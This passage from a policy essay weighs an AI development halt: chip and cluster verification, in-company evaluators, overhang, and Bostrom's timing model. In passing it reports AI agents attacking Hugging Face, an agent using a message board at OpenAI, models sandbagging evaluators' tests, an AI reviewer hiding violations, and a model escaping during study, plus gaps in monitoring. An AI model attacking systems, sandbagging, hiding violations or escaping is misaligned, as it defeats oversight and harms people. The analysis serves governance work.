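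Barnett doesn't estimate when it will be too late to act, and thinks people may recognise that point only after passing it. Barnett therefore wants governments to start now by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, paying for better monitoring and requiring companies to report what their models can do. They could also encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips, so that more of the hardware stays in large data centres.

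These measures would not stop research. Governments would need much the same tools to slow AI development as to halt it, so people who favor slowing it also have a good reason to support them. Uncertainty about timing is a weaker argument for an immediate halt, because these measures would keep a later halt possible for at least some time.

### Which parts of verification work today

Large data centres are fairly easy to find. One program for identifying them in satellite images found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller sites. A site with 10,000 H100s needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size, but one with 1,000 can use the same kind as a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find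 smaller sites.

A determined government could hide more, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the rest.

By MIRI's figures, 1,000 H100 chips could exceed its proposed training cap in 12 days, and 100 could do so in about four months. Satellites would probably miss both clusters, so governments would have to rely on sales records, spies and informants. Scher suggests offering asylum to informants' families and rewarding the informants, much as the US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects.

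| Task | State of the technology |
|---|---|
| Finding sites with 10,000 H100s or more | Mostly possible now, unless someone hides them well |
| Tracing chips to their owners | Possible now for most chips |
| Interviews, informants and intelligence gathering | Established in other fields |
| Confirming that chips are switched off | Possible now with inspectors on site |
| Telling training from ordinary use | Early prototypes |
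| Using AI to search code for forbidden research | Companies use similar tools to find bugs |
| Secure monitoring inside chips | Two to five years away, by MIRI's 2025 estimate |
| Finding every cluster of eight H100s | No known method |
| Proving that nobody has kept a model's weights | No known method |

The prototypes are not yet good enough for a treaty, because a government might spend heavily to defeat them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, using equipment that doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor. The recordings would be raw evidence of what the chips had done, but inspectors would need further methods to tell whether the work was legal.

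Governments can use export controls on AI chips to practise the kinds of checks a halt would require. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections of data centres as relatively established. It also proposes a new method in which officials ask a buyer to return particular chips at short notice. A buyer who had secretly resold them would struggle to comply. The United States could test such methods on its own exports before negotiating a treaty.

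If governments agreed to a halt tomorrow, they could enforce a crude version at large, known sites by switching off chips and stationing inspectors there. They could not yet be confident of catching small secret projects, or of preventing forbidden research if all the chips kept running.

### What evaluators inside a company could see

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Scher proposes a similar arrangement for a treaty and compares it to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice, since 1978, of keeping full-time inspectors at nuclear power plants.

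Evaluators with good access could see whether a company had stopped a declared training run, what its known clusters were running and whether its monitors were switched on. They could read internal messages and talk to worried staff. At OpenAI, they might have learned in May that an agent was using a message board.

Inspectors would struggle to review all the material a frontier company produces. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to leave most of their reading to AI agents, and a single incident produces far less material than a company does. Scher suggests that AI could review all the code at such companies, but inspectors would have to make sure that nobody had tricked the AI and that it was not hiding violations itself.

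Evaluators would also miss anything that happened outside the company's known systems. They could not find a secret government project, see what a rival was doing or tell whether a thief had copied the weights. Even inside the company, they could miss a small experiment on a researcher's own chips, or fail to notice that a model was deliberately doing badly on their tests.

China would also have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by an American company. Under MIRI's draft, both the US and Chinese governments could supply auditors for high-risk organisations.

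## What a halt would buy and what it would cost

Even if governments could enforce a halt, it would be worthwhile only if people used the time well. Sanders (2026), in *Pause AI Development NOW*, called for an immediate pause and quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In reply, Patel asked "Pause to do what?" and said that pausing right then would increase the risk of an AI takeover.

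### Patel's question and some answers

According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Patel would support a pause if it ensured that people could monitor the models about to speed up AI research, and that those models were reliably aligned and able to align their successors. He also warned that a global pause would be hard to sustain and that chips would pile up during it. If the pause collapsed, developers would have more computing power than before and might be no better at controlling what they built with it.

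Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself in a November interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said he wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal the technology at a critical moment, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that Christiano wants alignment to be ready too, and sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can.

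Security is a good answer to Patel's question, because companies can improve it without a stronger model and outsiders can test the result. Alignment could take much longer. Christiano thinks no current approach on its own has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years.

Some campaigners think a halt can begin before anyone settles its purpose, which is reasonable if it lasts only a few weeks. In a longer halt, the purpose affects what has to stop. If companies only need time to secure their weights, small training experiments can continue, but if the aim is to keep algorithms from improving, many of those experiments have to stop as well.

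Another worry is that a halt now would use up support for one later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that people might decide an early pause had been pointless and be less willing to pause when it mattered. Patel headlined a November debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), with a similar warning: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." The forum post *AI pause the case for ASAP* argues instead that a first pause would make a second more likely, and that nobody can stop AI development at the exact moment when stopping becomes important. OpenAI's experience fits this view a little better, since it paused some training in July and then some of its work on Astra in August. But a two-week stop at one company is much easier to repeat than a national moratorium.

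### What researchers could do with the time

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

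By contrast, Holden Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that researchers could already learn a huge amount from that year's models. He found it plausible that developers should spend decades either paused or alternating small increases in scale with further pauses. He later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy that dropped the company's promise to pause.

Amodei's argument also covers only one use of the time. Legislators can write laws, and engineers can secure data centres, however weak the models are. Amodei himself says that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing", and that was also true in 2023. MIRI estimated in 2025 that secure monitoring inside chips was two to five years away, so an effort that began in 2023 might have succeeded by now. Governments could have funded that work without a pause, but with one, AI models would have been weaker when the work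 was finished.

Different kinds of work call for different measures:

| Work | What it requires | Measure that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, inspections and chip monitoring | No new model | Halt or pacing |
| Securing weights and sandboxes | At most existing models, to play the attacker | Halt on training |
| Tracing misbehaviour to its cause in training | Existing models and small training runs | Halt on large training runs only |
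| Checking whether a safety method works on a stronger model | A somewhat stronger model | Pacing, with time to study each model |
| Repairing software before attackers can exploit it | A finished model that only defenders can use | Release restriction |
| Finding problems that only appear in wide use | Many users | General release with monitoring |

Much of the research on existing models remains undone, so researchers would have plenty to do during a halt of several months. For example, nobody has fully traced the attack on Hugging Face to particular training runs. After several years, though, researchers might run short of useful experiments or refine methods that fail on the next model. That is a good reason to allow a somewhat stronger model at some point, but it doesn't justify building at full speed before anyone has studied the current ones.

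### Overhang

An overhang is unused capacity, such as chips or ideas, that builds up during a halt and allows a sudden jump when the halt ends. Suppose again that developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, a ninefold gain. The table sets today's largest training run at 1 and compares three paths.

| Years from now | No halt | Two-year halt, then everything at once | Two-year halt, then a threefold step every six months |
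|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 81 | 81 | 3 |
| 3 | 729 | 729 | 27 |
| 4 | 6,561 | 6,561 | 243 |

If developers immediately use all the resources that accumulated during a halt, training runs from the second year on are as large as they would have been without it, but nobody has built or studied the models in between. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* described a milder version, in which progress partly catches up, so powerful AI arrives later but "crunch time" is shorter. A shorter crunch time matters most if the last models before the dangerous ones are the best to learn from.

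With threefold steps, people get six months with each new model, and after four years developers are still a year and a half behind where they would have been without a halt. But this only works if the authority behind the halt can still enforce the steps once the halt ends.

There is little direct evidence that the jump would be large, because no frontier developer is known to have stopped for more than a few weeks. A real overhang would probably be smaller than the table suggests. Investors pay for chips because they expect revenue from better models, so they would buy fewer during a long halt. Researchers could still accumulate ideas, since many need little computing power, but they would not know which ones worked at scale until large training runs resumed.

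The size of the jump also depends on what the halt covers. If chips kept tripling every year for two years but algorithms improved at a tenth of the usual rate, the jump would be about elevenfold, slightly more than one normal year of progress. If governments limited chip production too, little would accumulate. Overhang is therefore a serious objection to a halt that stops only large training runs and ends on a fixed date, but a much weaker one to a broader halt that ends in steps.

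Release restrictions create a similar backlog for the public. At a ninefold gain a year, a six-month delay leaves the public a factor of three behind what the company uses. If AI doubled the pace of research, the same delay would leave the public a factor of nine behind. When the restriction ended, people would have to adapt to the whole difference at once.

### Deaths and lost benefits

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he knows that a delay of that length can be fatal. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population.

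If a one-year halt delayed by a year medicine that would have prevented a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths, about 6 million people would die who could have lived. A 0.075% chance of human extinction would cause the same number of expected deaths among people now alive. A halt that reduced the chance of extinction by even a tenth of a percentage point would therefore save more people, on average, than would die from the delay. If people wasted the halt, those 6 million would die without any reduction in the risk of extinction.

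The delay to medicine might also be shorter than the halt. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of the most powerful ones would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach patients worldwide. Scientists could also keep using existing models to look for drugs. But if the largest medical gains depend on superintelligence, as Bostrom expects, existing models would be a poor substitute.

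The economic losses are harder to quantify. Fist and Khan, who wrote about pacing for the Institute for Progress, list abundant robotic labour among AI's possible benefits and call slowing AI down a drastic step. Their plan to move resources to other work would reduce the loss. Bostrom also worries that a pause could cause a recession, which might make people see the world as a fight over limited resources.

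### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's paper asks how long people now alive should want to wait for superintelligence. In its simplest version, they either launch one immediately or never do. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching then increases expected lifespan if

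(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. By this measure, launching is worthwhile as long as x is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, x would have to be below 33%.

In the next version people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best wait, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁, which Bostrom sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives zero or less, people should launch immediately.

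| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, people would launch after eight months, when the risk was still almost 19%. Another year would lower it by about two percentage points, which no longer makes up for the deaths the model predicts for that year.

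A more detailed version assumes that safety research goes faster once the finished system exists. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months, by 25% over the following year, and by 5% a year for five years after that. An initial risk of 20% drops to about 10.5% in the first 16 months, and the best time to launch under the model is at that point. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

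With imperfect safety tests, the best plan is to launch early if they go well and wait if they don't. In one scenario, adding the tests raises the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. This supports conditional halts over fixed dates, if the people in charge act on the test results.

Bostrom's short pause resembles a release restriction more than a halt on research, since the developer builds the system and studies it before full deployment. But he assumes that all the danger comes at launch, which is hard to accept after an unreleased AI model attacked Hugging Face. In the 16-month example, an 8% chance that the system escaped and killed everyone while researchers were studying it would cancel the gain in expected lifespan from waiting.

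#### Objections to the model

Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive, leaves future generations for later analysis, and says that his results do not by themselves support any policy. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), calls this a way to avoid responsibility for reckless conclusions. He points out that if safety research makes no progress, launching immediately is optimal under the simple timing model even at a 95% risk. He doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like that gamble in return for living to 1,000, and objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree first.

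A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that people care about things besides the length and quality of their lives, such as whether the world ends. Bostrom replied that he does not think his approach is right all things considered, but that it may be part of a more complicated view. Another commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality.

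The model also assumes too high a death rate. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year because that rate, held constant, gives a life expectancy of 40 years, but the actual rate is 0.75%. Most people alive today are too young to die during a short delay, so the model exaggerates the deaths during one more than threefold. At close to the actual rate, the best wait in the example with a 20% risk would be roughly ten years instead of eight months.

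Counting future generations makes a similar difference, even with Bostrom's own death rate. If people value the survival of later generations as much as the long lives of everyone now alive, the best wait in the same example is about seven years. If they value it ten times as much, the best wait is about 28 years. These figures assume that nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. The paper makes a good case that delay does real harm, but its short waits depend heavily on whose lives are counted and on how many people would die during the delay.

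People also have different interests in the timing. Someone who is old or gravely ill may not live to benefit from a delayed cure, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for a safer system. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier launch. Ill parents may still want a safe world for their children, but young people care about their parents too, so Bostrom expects these concerns to roughly balance out.

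### Who would hold power, and whether a halt would end

Hendrycks rejected a voluntary moratorium in 2025, but by November 2026 he was calling for a pause in frontier training. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that the entrepreneur Max Hodak told the same panel a training ban would need "an exhaustive surveillance state". A government that built such a system might keep it after the danger had passed.

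Bostrom thinks the danger depends on who imposes the pause:

- If a leading developer uses some of its lead for extra safety work, nobody needs new powers and the pause ends when a rival catches up. But it can't last long, because current leads are only a few months.
- A government moratorium can last longer. If it exempts national security, it may move AI from civilian companies to the military, where the public can see less of it.
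- A worldwide prohibition with good inspections could avoid that shift, but would leave nowhere for development to continue if the ban outlived its purpose.

A halt could become permanent without anyone choosing that. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. If the officials in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades. Grace compares people who fear a permanent halt to a person on fire who refuses help because they might never get warm again.

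The two biology pauses ended within about three years, which supports Grace's argument. But a worldwide ban on superintelligence would be much broader and would need strong public support, which might make it harder to lift.

Continuing without a halt can also concentrate power, because the gap between a company's private models and the ones it sells may grow. Fist and Khan cite the United Fruit Company, which successfully lobbied for a military coup in Guatemala, as an example of what a company with too much power can do. A release restriction makes this concentration of power worse because it lengthens the period of private use. A halt on training would keep the gap from growing, especially if companies released the models they had already finished and judged safe. But it would also protect the companies with the best existing models from competitors that might otherwise have overtaken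 them.

### What the public loses under each measure

During a training halt, people can keep using the models they already have, so they lose nothing until the next model would have come out. A release restriction deprives them of a finished model immediately.

Suppose a company has just finished a model that would be worth 4 units a month more to the public than the one on sale. It would normally finish a successor every six months, each worth another 4 units a month. The table shows what the public loses if the government bans new releases for six months, or if it allows the new model's release but stops training for six months.

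| Measure | First six months | Next six months | Each later six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release ban | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Training halt, then full catch-up | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Training halt, no catch-up | 0 | 24 | 24 |

The company's total loss from the release ban is limited to 24 units because it keeps working and can release both models when the ban ends. After a training halt, the company may stay one model behind, and the loss would then continue for years. It catches up only if it uses the chips and ideas that accumulated during the halt, so the overhang that makes a halt more dangerous also reduces the company's loss.

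The table leaves out harm. The release ban may be worth losing 24 units if criminals would misuse the new model, but the loss is just as large if the real danger is that the successor escapes during testing.

A company can reduce the cost of a halt by continuing to improve its products. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, favours a plan in which a company stops work on new capabilities, moves the staff who were doing it to alignment and products, and resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause. Its customers might then get better tools built on the same models, and the company would keep its revenue.

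Release restrictions can affect users without warning. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, and *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that the government then restricted access to OpenAI's models too. A halt on training that summer would have let those customers keep the models they were already using. The companies and their investors would have borne most of the losses at first, and the public would have lost out only once better models were overdue.
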